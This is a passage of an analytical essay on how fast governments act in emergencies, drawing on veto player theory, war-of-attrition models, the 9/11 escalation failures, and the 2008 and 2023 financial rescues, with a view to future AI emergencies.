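Most people in the argument over NSPM-13 took the side of the agency they had worked for. Pentagon veterans defended delegation, while State Department veterans wanted more review. But Bolton and Daniel, who had both worked on the National Security Council staff under different presidents, took opposite sides.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) argued that the president chooses most of the important participants and sets the rules they follow. A president can dismiss a department head, move a task to another agency, support or cut a budget, and decide whose advice to hear. On this view, agencies act independently mostly when the president isn't paying attention.

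Krasner took his counterexamples from the Cuban missile crisis, the case Allison had studied. The secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was much less warlike than the generals. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had no department to defend. Robert Kennedy had one, but Krasner thought he and the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president above all. After a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site, but the president overruled it.

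Krasner also thought Allison had exaggerated the quarrel over U-2 pilots. He put the time lost to infighting at five days, though his count relied partly on a doubtful report of an engine failure on 9 October. He argued that the earlier restrictions on flights reflected the president's own interests, and CIA records later largely supported this.

If Krasner is right, a president who cares about an emergency can end a dispute between departments in minutes. But the president has to hear about the dispute first, and can attend to only a few things in a day. Krasner also conceded that in a short crisis the president may have to accept whatever options the agencies bring, because there is no time to improve them.

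Agencies may also fail to carry out an order once it is given. Kennedy told the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba to give Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time to think. Allison inferred from the location of the first boarding that the Navy had probably left its ships where they were, though he admitted that part of this was speculation. Krasner found Allison more convincing on how agencies carry out decisions than on how presidents make them.

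Leaders who respond by cutting the agencies out risk misjudging the situation. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost found that leaders were more likely to misjudge a conflict when they shut their agencies out of decisions or kept them from sharing information with one another. Jost drew on data about national security institutions in many countries and detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Agencies that discuss decisions together can correct one another's mistakes, and they take more care over advice that a rival will examine. Some leaders still prefer to keep them apart, because well-informed agencies that talk to one another can also more easily challenge the leader.

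Jost studied the quality of decisions about war, so his findings don't show how long consultation takes or how it would work in an AI emergency. They do suggest that a president who takes away agencies' power to delay a decision should still get their information. The White House could send every department the plan, give them an hour to object, and go ahead unless a named official decided to stop. An hour might be enough for the Justice Department to spot a legal problem it had seen before, but the State Department might need longer to find out how a foreign government would react. Its warning would then arrive after the order had gone out.

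## Do states with more veto players respond more slowly?

A president can overrule a department but not the Senate, and a prime minister who depends on a coalition partner can't safely ignore it. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) introduced the term "veto players" for people and bodies that can block decisions in this way. The argument that countries with many veto players cope badly with crises usually rests on Tsebelis's theory.

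### Which policies can pass

In Tsebelis's model, each veto player prefers policies closer to its own favorite. A proposal can replace the status quo, the policy already in force, only if every veto player prefers the proposal. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that meet this condition the winset.

Suppose a single number measures how strictly a government regulates its banks, and the status quo is 0. A veto player whose favorite policy is 5 prefers anything between 0 and 10 to the status quo, because everything in that range is closer to 5 than 0 is. A player at 3 prefers anything between 0 and 6. If the law requires both to agree, only policies between 0 and 6 can pass.

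| Status quo | Favorite policies of the veto players | Policies that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Between 0 and 10 |
| 0 | 3 and 5 | Between 0 and 6 |
| 0 | 3, 4 and 5 | Between 0 and 6 |
| 0 | −1, 3 and 5 | None |
| −10 | −1, 3 and 5 | Between −10 and 8 |

Another veto player can remove policies from the winset but cannot add any, because every policy outside it is already rejected by at least one existing player. Adding a player at 4 changes nothing, because that player accepts anything up to 8 and the player at 3 is still harder to satisfy. A player at −1 wants looser rules than the present ones and so blocks every move toward stricter ones.

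The last row shows how a crisis can change this. After a string of bank failures, rules that seemed adequate a month ago may look far too lax. The law is the same, but relative to what people now want, the status quo has dropped to −10. Even the player at −1 would then accept anything up to 8. The three players could agree on nothing before, but now there is a wide range of policies they all prefer to the status quo, though they may still disagree over which one to choose.

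To compare countries, researchers have to decide who counts as a veto player. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) starts with the bodies whose consent the constitution requires. If a stable majority controls one of them, he counts the parties in that majority instead. He then drops any player whose views fall between those of the others. Britain under a single-party government has one veto player. The United States usually has three: the president, the House and the Senate.

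The number of veto players also depends on the procedure a government uses. After the French right won a parliamentary majority under President Mitterrand, a Socialist, he refused to sign the new government's ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007) point out in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* that more veto players can even lead to larger changes. In the bank example, a player at 3 who governs alone would move the policy from 0 to 3. If a player at 5 joins the government and writes the proposals, the policy moves to 5, which the player at 3 still prefers to 0. Gehlbach and Malesky looked for this effect in 24 post-communist countries. Having more veto players was associated with more economic reform while the old socialist system was largely intact and most politicians wanted to leave it,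 but with less reform after the first reforms, when politicians disagreed about the direction of change.

Veto player theory does not model time. If the winset is empty, meaning that no policy is preferred to the status quo by every veto player, deadlock lasts as long as preferences and the status quo stay the same. If the winset is large, agreement could still take an hour or a year. To draw conclusions about delay, we need a theory in which waiting leaves the players worse off.

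### How long a standoff lasts

Economists borrowed the "war of attrition" model from biology, where two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. Both lose something by fighting, but each keeps going because the other might quit first.

In the simple version in Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004), each side would gain v by outlasting the other and loses c for every day the standoff continues. A side is indifferent between quitting and waiting one more day when the chance that the other side quits that day, multiplied by v, equals c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side therefore quits at a rate of c/v per day. With two sides, the combined rate is 2c/v, so the expected delay is v/(2c) days.

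Suppose two coalition parties agree that a bank needs rescuing but disagree over whose voters will pay. The party that gives way will bear €100 million more than the one that holds out, and each day of delay costs each party's voters €10 million. The expected delay is 100/(2 × 10), or 5 days, and there is about a 14 percent chance that it exceeds 10 days. On average, waiting costs the two sides €100 million in total, as much as the winner gains.

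The expected delay falls to 2.5 days if the daily cost doubles and rises to 10 days if the amount at stake doubles. If both double, the delay stays at 5 days but each day is twice as damaging, so a worse emergency does not necessarily produce a faster agreement.

The formula is better for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting, because the same game has other equilibria in which one side gives way immediately. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that the game generally has a continuum of equilibria when neither side knows the other's costs.

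The best-known political application is Alesina and Drazen's *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), which tries to explain why governments let deficits and inflation grow when everyone can see that the policy has to end. In the model, two groups agree that taxes must rise, but one of them will have to pay more than half of the increase. Each group knows how much it suffers from the delay but not how much the other does. As the standoff continues, each learns that the other suffers less than it might have, until the group that suffers more gives in.

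Alesina and Drazen find that both the conflict and the uncertainty are necessary for a delay. If each group knew how much delay hurt the other, the weaker one would concede immediately. If they had to split the cost equally, neither would gain by waiting. They wait longer when the split is more unequal, or when something cushions the damage, such as wages that rise automatically with prices.

France in the 1920s is their main example. In the autumn of 1922, a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. Conservatives, who wanted higher indirect taxes, and Socialists, who wanted a tax on capital, joined to vote it down. For eighteen months the Chamber of Deputies did nothing about the deficit, while inflation rose and money left the country. A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924, but the left won that spring's election and then argued among itself.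 Raymond Poincaré finally stabilized the budget in 1926, with measures much like those he had proposed in 1924. Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but its Conservatives were strong enough to impose their own solution quickly.

Visible losses can end a standoff much sooner. In October 2008, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bank rescue four days after voting one down.

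In this model, the number of veto players matters less than how much they stand to gain by holding out. A veto makes it easy for a group to hold out, but a country with two bitterly opposed veto players could easily take longer to act than one with five who have agreed how to divide the cost.

### Evidence from deficits

*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tests the idea on a large sample of rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. It counts a country as in fiscal crisis if its deficit was at least 4.75 percent of GDP, which put it in the worst quarter of the sample. It then measures how much the deficit changed over the next four years, with more than 2,300 observations for the first year.

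| Years after the crisis year | Deficit cut without a directly elected president (points of GDP) | Deficit cut with a directly elected president (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Countries without a directly elected president took about three years to make the cut that the others made in one. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.9 points after one year to 1.3 after four, so at least part of the gap was due to delay rather than a permanent difference in policy.

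Presidential systems did better, which is awkward for veto player theory. Tsebelis counts an independent president as an extra veto player, so change should be harder in these systems. Alesina and colleagues instead treat them as strong governments because the legislature can't remove the president with a vote of no confidence.

Their other measure, which rates the legal and political constraints on a country's executive from 1 (fewest) to 7 (most), fits the theory better. Their estimates imply a first-year deficit cut of about 3.6 points at the bottom of the scale and 1.2 at the top. Governments with almost no constraints include dictatorships, which can push the costs onto people who have no say, and Alesina and colleagues warn that a government able to stabilize quickly isn't necessarily a better one. Unusually large deficits tend to shrink anyway, so crises probably explain less of the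 cuts than the table suggests.

### Evidence from bills and reforms

Timing individual laws is a more direct test. Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* tracked 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and other social entitlements through the parliaments of Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between the late 1980s and 2003. Some bills came from the cabinet and others from governing-party members of parliament acting without it.

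Bills from members of parliament took longer and were less likely to pass when the government contained more parties or when those parties were further apart. A second chamber measurably slowed these bills only when both the opposition controlled it and the bill legally required its consent.

For cabinet bills, Däubler found no delay from any of these causes. About 96 percent of them became law, compared with 25 percent of the bills from government-party members. The likely reason is that ministers settle their disagreements, and find out what the opposition will accept, before they introduce a bill. That bargaining still takes time, but the study measures only the time after a bill is introduced. A crisis bill would normally come from the cabinet, so the study can't show how long veto players would delay it.

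The largest test of Tsebelis's theory in this group counted reforms but did not time them. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used more than 1,000 country reports to identify about 5,600 economic and social reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. They found no support for the theory in its pure form. Across all types of government, wider ideological differences between the governing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

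The theory did work for one type of government, the minimal winning cabinet, in which every party is needed for a majority. As the distance between the most left-wing and most right-wing parties rose from its smallest to its largest value, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14. It makes sense that the theory fits these cabinets better than others, because a party the government can do without has a much weaker veto, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it. Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced about 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank, which fits the idea that a crisis leaves every party unhappy with the status quo.

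Researchers can easily get a result that favors veto players by choosing the right definition. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that researchers have built many indices that rank countries quite differently, so at least one will probably correlate with whatever outcome they study. Case studies have the same weakness. When a powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, one scholar kept the veto player explanation by counting the British executive as several players.

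### When a party fears the measure will last

Parties that agree about an emergency may still refuse to act on it because they expect the response to remain in place after the crisis. *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions* (Andersson and Lindvall, 2018) models this problem with two parties and two periods. In the model, a crisis does permanent damage unless the government raises some policy, such as financial regulation, to a certain level in the first period.

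When parties share power, each can block the reversal of a crisis measure, so a party that dislikes the measure has to weigh the crisis against the risk of being stuck with the response. That risk is smaller when one party governs alone, because whoever wins the next election can reverse the measure.

The table applies their formulas to an invented case. Policy runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Party A prefers 0.8 and party B prefers 0.2. Each percentage is the smallest loss in policy quality that would make the government act.

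| Policy level that would avert the crisis | A governs alone | B governs alone | A and B share power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always acts | 9% | 8% |
| 0.7 | Always acts | 14% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 27% | 34% |

When a crisis requires a small change, the coalition acts at a slightly lower level of harm than B would alone, but when it requires a large change, the coalition acts only at a higher level of harm than either party would need alone. The response also depends a lot on who is in power, since A alone responds to almost anything.

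Andersson and Lindvall don't model measures that expire, but under their assumptions expiry would help. In the middle row, if the policy automatically returned to 0.5 after the first period, B would agree to act at about 9 percent harm instead of 18. Writing an end date into an emergency measure might therefore shorten the initial bargaining. B would have to believe the measure would end on that date, though, and governments often renew temporary powers.

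In the same model, governments that share power are better at paying now for benefits later. The coalition makes every worthwhile investment, because neither party can take all of the benefits. A party governing alone worries that its rival will be in office when the investment pays off. With A and B as far apart as in the table, a party governing alone invests only if each €10 spent brings back at least €12.20. If this holds outside the model, countries that find it hardest to agree in a crisis may also have prepared best for it.

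The model is about whether governments act, but the paper links it to studies of financial crises, where speed matters a great deal. One of those studies found that developed countries with many veto players more often failed to defend a fixed exchange rate against speculators.

### Too many veto players, or too few

The political scientist Andrew MacIntyre argued in *Institutions and Investors* (2001) that a government can also have too few veto players. He compared Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand in the 1997 Asian financial crisis and asked why investors fled some faster than others.

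Thailand had a coalition government of six parties, any of which could bring it down by leaving. The government needed to close failing finance companies, but politicians in one of the parties had interests in such companies, and the coalition put off the decision for months. In Indonesia, President Suharto could decide almost anything alone. He postponed a list of expensive construction projects to reassure investors, then quickly revived fifteen of them. He could act fast, but investors could not rely on his decisions lasting, so his announcements did little to calm the markets.

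MacIntyre concluded that the risk for investors is U-shaped. It is high when very few people hold a veto, because policy can change suddenly, and when many do, because policy can't change when it has to. The Philippines, which fell between the extremes, lost less investment. But he compared only four countries, and the Philippines had also had a smaller lending boom before the crisis. Andersson and Lindvall cite MacIntyre as evidence that sharing power impedes the response to banking crises, but he also argued that concentrating power in very few hands creates risk.

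A government's ability to stick to a decision matters when the response depends on people outside the government. Banks, companies and foreign allies have to commit money or staff based on an official's promise, and they may wait if they think the official will soon change course. In that case, a faster decision doesn't speed up the overall response, because the delay has moved into execution.

### The spring of 2020

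The coronavirus pandemic gave dozens of governments nearly the same problem within a few weeks, which makes it an unusually good test of how fast they act. Sebhatu and colleagues compared when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as closing schools and restricting movement. Countries with stronger democratic institutions reacted more slowly, but were also more influenced by what other countries did. Most governments adopted the same measures within about two weeks of one another in March 2020. Copying seems to have reduced whatever delay democratic institutions caused.

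The number of veto players did not reliably predict which countries acted first. Belgium had a minority caretaker government when the virus arrived, as well as regional governments with wide powers. It announced a national lockdown on 17 March. Britain, where one party had a majority of 80 seats, announced its own on 23 March. Both countries passed 100 confirmed cases in the first week of March. Belgium has about a sixth of Britain's population, so its outbreak was more severe per person. That may explain some of the difference, but it is hard to see how veto players could explain why Britain took six days longer.

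Federal systems responded early in some places and late in others, because a state government that can act within its own borders doesn't need the other states' consent. California's governor ordered people to stay at home on 19 March, while South Carolina's waited until 6 April. In Germany, Bavaria announced restrictions two days before the chancellor and the leaders of all sixteen states agreed on national ones. Acting state by state works better against a disease that is spreading unevenly than against a threat that needs the same action everywhere at once.

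Tsebelis's theory concerns policy changes that require several players to agree, but many of the first pandemic orders in 2020 did not. Britain's health secretary made the lockdown regulations on 26 March under a public health law from 1984, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May.

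## Why does a warning take so long to reach someone who can act on it?

A minister who can act alone, as Britain's health secretary did in March 2020, still has to hear that something is wrong. The warning often starts with someone much more junior and moves along an escalation chain, the people it must pass through to reach someone allowed to act. In a typical disease outbreak, telling the health authority takes less than a day. That delay matters little with measles, but on 11 September 2001, four airliners crashed between about 20 and 45 minutes after hijackers took control.

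### What each link costs

Each handoff delays a warning in three ways. The sender has to put the message in a form the next person understands. The recipient has to decide whether it should go higher. If it should, they have to find the right person, who may be in a meeting or may have changed jobs.

Suppose six people must each forward a warning before it reaches someone who can act on it, and each takes 4 minutes to decide whether to forward it, 3 to find the next person and 1 to pass the message on. The warning takes 48 minutes to arrive. Instant messaging would save at most 6 minutes, while a reliable list of who is on duty could save up to 18. Removing two people from the chain would save 16. The warning might also never arrive. If each of the six people forwards a genuine warning 90 percent of the time, it gets through only 53 percent of the time.

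The people who relay a warning still do something useful when they check it first, because most odd signals are harmless. Before 2001, American air traffic controllers who lost contact with a plane could spend five minutes or more trying to restore contact before they raised an alarm, according to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and reported in 2004.

All three problems appear in its account of that morning. At 8:24 a hijacker on American Airlines Flight 11 said over the radio, "We have some planes." The controller couldn't make out the words, so a manager had a colleague listen to the tape. The traffic control center in Boston confirmed at 9:05 that the hijacker had said "planes", in the plural, by which time a second plane had hit the World Trade Center. At about 8:55 a manager in New York had tried to tell regional managers that this second plane had been hijacked,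 but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably the first, and refused to be disturbed.

Finding people was just as hard. Everything was supposed to go through one "hijack coordinator" at the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. A member of the 9/11 Commission later told FAA officials at a hearing that investigators had struggled to find two witnesses who named the same person as coordinator on the day of the attacks.

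### From the radar screen to the fighter base

The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* sets out how the FAA was meant to get military help with a hijacking:

1. The pilot tells the air traffic controller by radio, or sets the plane's transponder to the hijack code, 7500.
2. The controller tells a supervisor, who tells the managers above, all the way up to FAA headquarters in Washington.
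3. The hijack coordinator asks the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon for a fighter escort.
4. The command center asks the Office of the Secretary of Defense for approval.
5. The order goes down through NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, from Colorado to a regional headquarters in Florida and then to a sector headquarters in New York State.
6. The sector tells a fighter base to launch.

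A warning had to pass through at least nine links between the controller and the base. Even then, the fighters were only supposed to follow five miles behind the airliner and watch. The planners had assumed that the hijacked plane would be easy to find, that there would be time for all the calls, and that the hijackers would want to land.

| Flight | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | Air defense sector hears | Crash | Notice |
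|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, but only that the plane was missing | 9:37 | None |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The military got nine minutes' warning before American 11 crashed on September 11 because Boston's air traffic controllers broke protocol and called it directly. FAA headquarters heard about the hijacking at 8:32 but never asked the Pentagon for fighters. Boston started calling the military at 8:34. It tried a base in Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters on alert, and reached the air defense sector at 8:38. Colonel Robert Marr, who ran the sector, phoned General Larry Arnold in Florida, who told him to launch two fighters and "get authorities later". They took off at 8:53, six minutes after the crash.

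When reports go up a chain of command, people at the same level may not learn what their colleagues know. When American 77 vanished from radar at 8:56, the controller in Indianapolis knew nothing about the hijackings and concluded that it had crashed. His center asked the Air Force to look for wreckage. It also reported the loss at 9:09 to an FAA regional office, which took 15 minutes to tell headquarters.

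With United 93, the delay was in deciding whether to ask the military for help. FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking by 9:34. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national Command Center in Virginia answered that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters about fighters, and an official replied that everybody had just left the room. Nobody had asked the military for help by 10:03, when the hijackers crashed the plane in Pennsylvania as passengers fought to retake it.

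Some officials thought the military already knew about the hijackings. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told the 9/11 Commission that he had assumed the Pentagon was listening to the FAA's hijacking conference call, as it always had in his 30 years at the agency. The Pentagon officer responsible was checking the call only now and then.

Mistakes also travel faster through a shorter chain. At 9:21 Boston passed on a report that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, 35 minutes after it had crashed. In response, the sector ordered fighters up from Langley, Virginia, within three minutes. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. An extra check might have stopped the false report, but the same check on the earlier, accurate report about American 11 would have used up some of the nine minutes' warning it gave.

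General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, testified that the military could have shot down the planes that hit the towers and the Pentagon if the FAA had passed on what it knew immediately. That seems optimistic, at least for the first plane. He assumed that the order to shoot would have come as quickly as the information, but it is hard to imagine anyone ordering pilots to kill a planeload of passengers while officials still expected hijackers to land and negotiate.

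### The order to shoot

Before 2001, officials understood that an order to shoot down an airliner had to come from the president or the secretary of defense. On the morning of September 11, President Bush was in Florida, and his phone lines kept cutting out. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had gone to help with the rescue outside the Pentagon, and staff were still looking for him at 9:46.

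Vice President Cheney gave the authorization from a shelter at the White House between 10:10 and 10:15, when an aide told him that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away. He said he relied on an earlier conversation with Bush, who confirmed the order in a call at 10:18. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service was getting the plane's position from the FAA, which may have been tracking its projected path rather than its radar signal.

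A White House officer relayed the authorization to the Pentagon's command center between 10:14 and 10:19. The air defense sector received it at 10:31, in a message from Arnold's staff, 28 minutes after United 93 had crashed. The 9/11 Commission estimates that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had kept flying.

Marr and his staff then did not pass the order to the pilots over Washington and New York, because they weren't sure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots' instructions were still to identify planes by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already brought down a couple of planes.

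Eberhart told the 9/11 Commission that his officers were as worried about hitting the wrong airliner as about failing to stop a hijacked one. Arnold added that in training, commanders give permission to fire only when pilots need it, and these pilots had not yet been sent after a particular plane. Commissioner Timothy Roemer objected that an order this unusual is more likely to cause a mistake if pilots hear it at the last moment.

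The officers had good reason to be careful. At about 10:30 the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again authorized pilots to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. But nobody told the White House that the sector hadn't passed the order on to the pilots, so Cheney and Rumsfeld talked as if the pilots had received it.

Meanwhile, orders reached other pilots by a much shorter route, through the Secret Service. The general in charge of the National Guard fighters at Andrews, a base just outside Washington, contacted the service after hearing secondhand that it wanted fighters in the air. An agent relayed instructions to him from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. Pilots who took off from Andrews from 10:42 on could decide for themselves whether to fire, so two groups of fighters were now circling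 Washington under very different rules. Bush and Cheney said they hadn't known about the Andrews planes, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters did either.

### The order to land

The decision to clear the sky took far less time. Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's Command Center. At 9:25, the Command Center ordered a stop to all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42, it learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

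About 4,500 planes were in the air when Sliney ordered them to land. The FAA's written advisory suspending operations went out more than an hour later, at 11:06. Controllers had cleared the sky of commercial and private flights by 12:16, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021).

Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Department of Transportation said its secretary, Norman Mineta, had grounded all flights at 9:25, but AIN (2007), an aviation news publication, reported that controllers in New York had begun stopping traffic in their own area at 9:06. Steve Brown, a former FAA official, recalled in AIN (2026) that his team got the job on a secure video call with Cheney and Mineta. Belger's testimony helps reconcile these accounts. He said people at the department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time; Sliney acted without waiting for them.

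A commissioner suggested to Sliney that neither decision had been his to make. Sliney replied that he believed he had the authority, and Belger agreed. It helped that the FAA stopped traffic somewhere almost every day, so only the scale was new. Sliney also ran the system he was giving orders to, and there was hardly anyone between him and the controllers.

An unnecessary order to land would also have done much less harm than an unnecessary order to shoot, because it would have stranded many passengers rather than killed them. Sliney's success is a good argument for letting operations managers halt operations on their own authority, but a much weaker one for letting them use force.

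After the September 11 attacks, the FAA set up direct lines to NORAD and a conference call that stays open at all times. In 2004, Sliney, who was then managing air traffic around New York, described to the 9/11 Commission how they worked. When an unidentified plane approached the city at 300 knots, or 5 nautical miles a minute, NORAD knew within minutes and asked him whether he was requesting fighters. He didn't know if he was allowed to. By the time officials on the call agreed that he was, the plane, which was taking photographs, had passed Manhattan. The new lines had made it quick to pass a message and find the right people, but Sliney also needed to know in advance what he could decide.

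### Forty reports and eight people

Governments have long reporting chains partly because no one person can read everything. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats managers as people who can process only a limited amount of information at once, and works out how to arrange them to get an answer soonest.

In the simplest version, a manager takes one step to read a report and combine it with what they already have. One person with 40 reports therefore needs 40 steps. Eight people can read five reports each in 5 steps, which leaves eight separate summaries. They then merge the summaries in pairs, from eight to four, then two, then one. This takes 3 more steps, for a total of 8.

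*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) explains that, in general, P people need N/P + log₂P steps to read and merge N reports. The formula is exact when P is a power of 2 and N is divisible by P. Doubling the staff halves the reading time but adds a round of merging.

| Who combines the 40 reports | Steps |
|---|---|
| One person | 40 |
| Seven people in a regular pyramid: four read, two merge, one finishes | 14 |
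| Eight people who all read, after which one merges the other seven summaries | 12 |
| Eight people who all read, then merge in pairs | 8 |
| Twenty people who all read, then merge in pairs | 7 |

The pyramid is slow because its three senior people have nothing to do until the first summaries arrive. In Radner's fastest arrangement, everyone starts by reading reports, including the person at the top. Adding twelve people to that arrangement saves only one step, and a staff larger than twenty would not help, because each person needs at least two reports to combine.

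The model leaves out most of what went wrong in 2001. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) lists its assumptions, including that nobody makes mistakes and that sending a result to someone else takes no time. If every handover instead takes 4 steps, eight people need 20 steps, the same as four people. Twenty people need 27 steps, two more than two people need.

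Mistakes do less damage in Radner's arrangement. Schulte and Grüner had managers sometimes choose the wrong option at random, and found that this arrangement still picked the best option more often than either of two more conventional hierarchies.

A bigger problem is that the model covers only tasks, such as adding up numbers, in which it doesn't matter how the reports are grouped. Controllers in Indianapolis began to doubt that American 77 had crashed only when they learned of the other hijackings. If one person hears about a missing plane and another hears about a hijacking elsewhere, and each leaves the unusual detail out of their summary, merging the summaries won't recover it.

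Later models suggest that urgent work needs flatter organizations. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) finds that hierarchies tend to lose layers as urgency rises, provided specialists are much more productive than generalists. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that the best hierarchies become smaller and leave more decisions to lower levels when conditions change faster.

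### Who can stop the flight deck?

Some organizations already work this way. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that authority on an aircraft carrier was much more flexible in practice than the researchers had expected from its steep formal hierarchy. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first, and won't be punished for being wrong. A patient safety newsletter, APSF (2003), summarizes the wider finding as decisions moving down to the lowest level that can carry them out.

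This takes a lot of preparation. No one on or off the ship knows every task involved in flying the aircraft safely, as Rochlin and colleagues point out, so the crew depends on experience built up over years of continuous operation. Sailors need to know their own jobs well enough to recognize trouble, and their officers have to accept some false alarms. The FAA came close to meeting these conditions for directing traffic, which its controllers did all day. It was much less ready for hijackings. By 2001, its controllers and managers had not had to coordinate with the military over a hijacking since 1993.

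The research has two weaknesses as a guide for governments. The Berkeley group chose organizations that already had good safety records, so it couldn't show that flexible authority kept them safe. It also studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, and *Organizing for Reliability* warns that these may not be typical of the whole carrier, let alone the Navy.

A warning about an AI system might have to go from a company engineer to a regulator and then to a security agency, and the three might never have worked together. Laws that set deadlines for reporting AI incidents can get the warning as far as the regulator. People on a flight deck know one another's jobs and practice together constantly. Strangers in different organizations would need regular joint drills before they could rely on one another in the same way.

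## How much time is lost when legal authority is missing or unclear?

A warning can reach the right official within minutes and still lead to no action, because the official lacks the legal power to act or, like Sliney with the unidentified plane, doesn't know whether they have it.

When a crisis begins, officials may already have the legal power to act, called a standing authority, or they may need the legislature to create it. Sometimes the power exists, but officials doubt that it covers the case or argue over who holds it. The time spent passing a new law is easy to measure, but delays caused by doubt are much harder to measure because officials who decide they probably can't act rarely leave a dated record of that decision.

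### Two rescues in one month

On Friday 12 September 2008, the insurance company AIG warned the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it was running out of cash. At 9 p.m. the following Tuesday, the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a loan of up to $85 billion. It used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a Depression-era power to lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five of its governors agreed. The law caused little of the four-day wait. On Monday, officials were still trying to persuade private banks to lend the money instead.

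Section 13(3) allowed secured loans but did not let the government buy bad assets or bank shares. *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (Shah, 2009) describes a series of improvised rescues that began with the investment bank Bear Stearns in March. After the AIG rescue, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wanted a single $700 billion fund and sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September.

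The House rejected the resulting bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September. The Dow Jones index fell 777.68 points that day, its biggest one-day points loss until then, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). The Senate passed a new version on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 to 171, after 32 Democrats and 26 Republicans switched to yes, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Congress Enacts Legislation Aimed at Easing Financial Crisis*. President Bush signed it the same day.

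Creating the power therefore took 13 days. The Treasury made its first payments to banks 25 days after that, on 28 October. In the meantime, it had decided to buy bank shares before any mortgage assets. So the missing law accounts for at most about a third of the time between the proposal and the first payment.

Congress did useful work in those 13 days. Paulson's draft would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The final law added oversight and released the money in stages, starting with $250 billion. But some of the changes mainly served to win votes. McEowen points out in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* that the Senate attached extensions of tax breaks.

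Preparation could have saved only the part of this time spent writing the bill. Treasury staff had outlined a similar fund in April 2008, but officials doubted that Congress would approve anything so large before the emergency was obvious to everyone.

The comparison with AIG also overstates how much time was lost for lack of authority, since lending to one company is a much smaller decision than creating a $700 billion fund. And officials sometimes blame the law for a choice they made for other reasons. Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, said they had no legal way to save the investment bank Lehman Brothers because it lacked enough collateral. Lehman went bankrupt the day before the AIG loan. The economist Laurence Ball later examined the records and argued that Lehman had enough collateral and that officials had never seriously checked. If Ball is right, a more generous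 law would not have saved Lehman.

### A weekend in March 2023

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank had withdrawn $42 billion by the end of Thursday 9 March 2023, according to My Central Oregon's *Silicon Valley Bank collapse*. Regulators closed the bank on Friday. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and a 1991 law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to deal with a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund. Under that rule, large depositors would probably have had to wait for some of their money and might have lost part of it.

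The same law has an exception for failures that threaten the wider economy. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) lists the approvals it requires:

1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommends the exception in writing.
2. At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board does the same.
3. The Treasury secretary consults the president.
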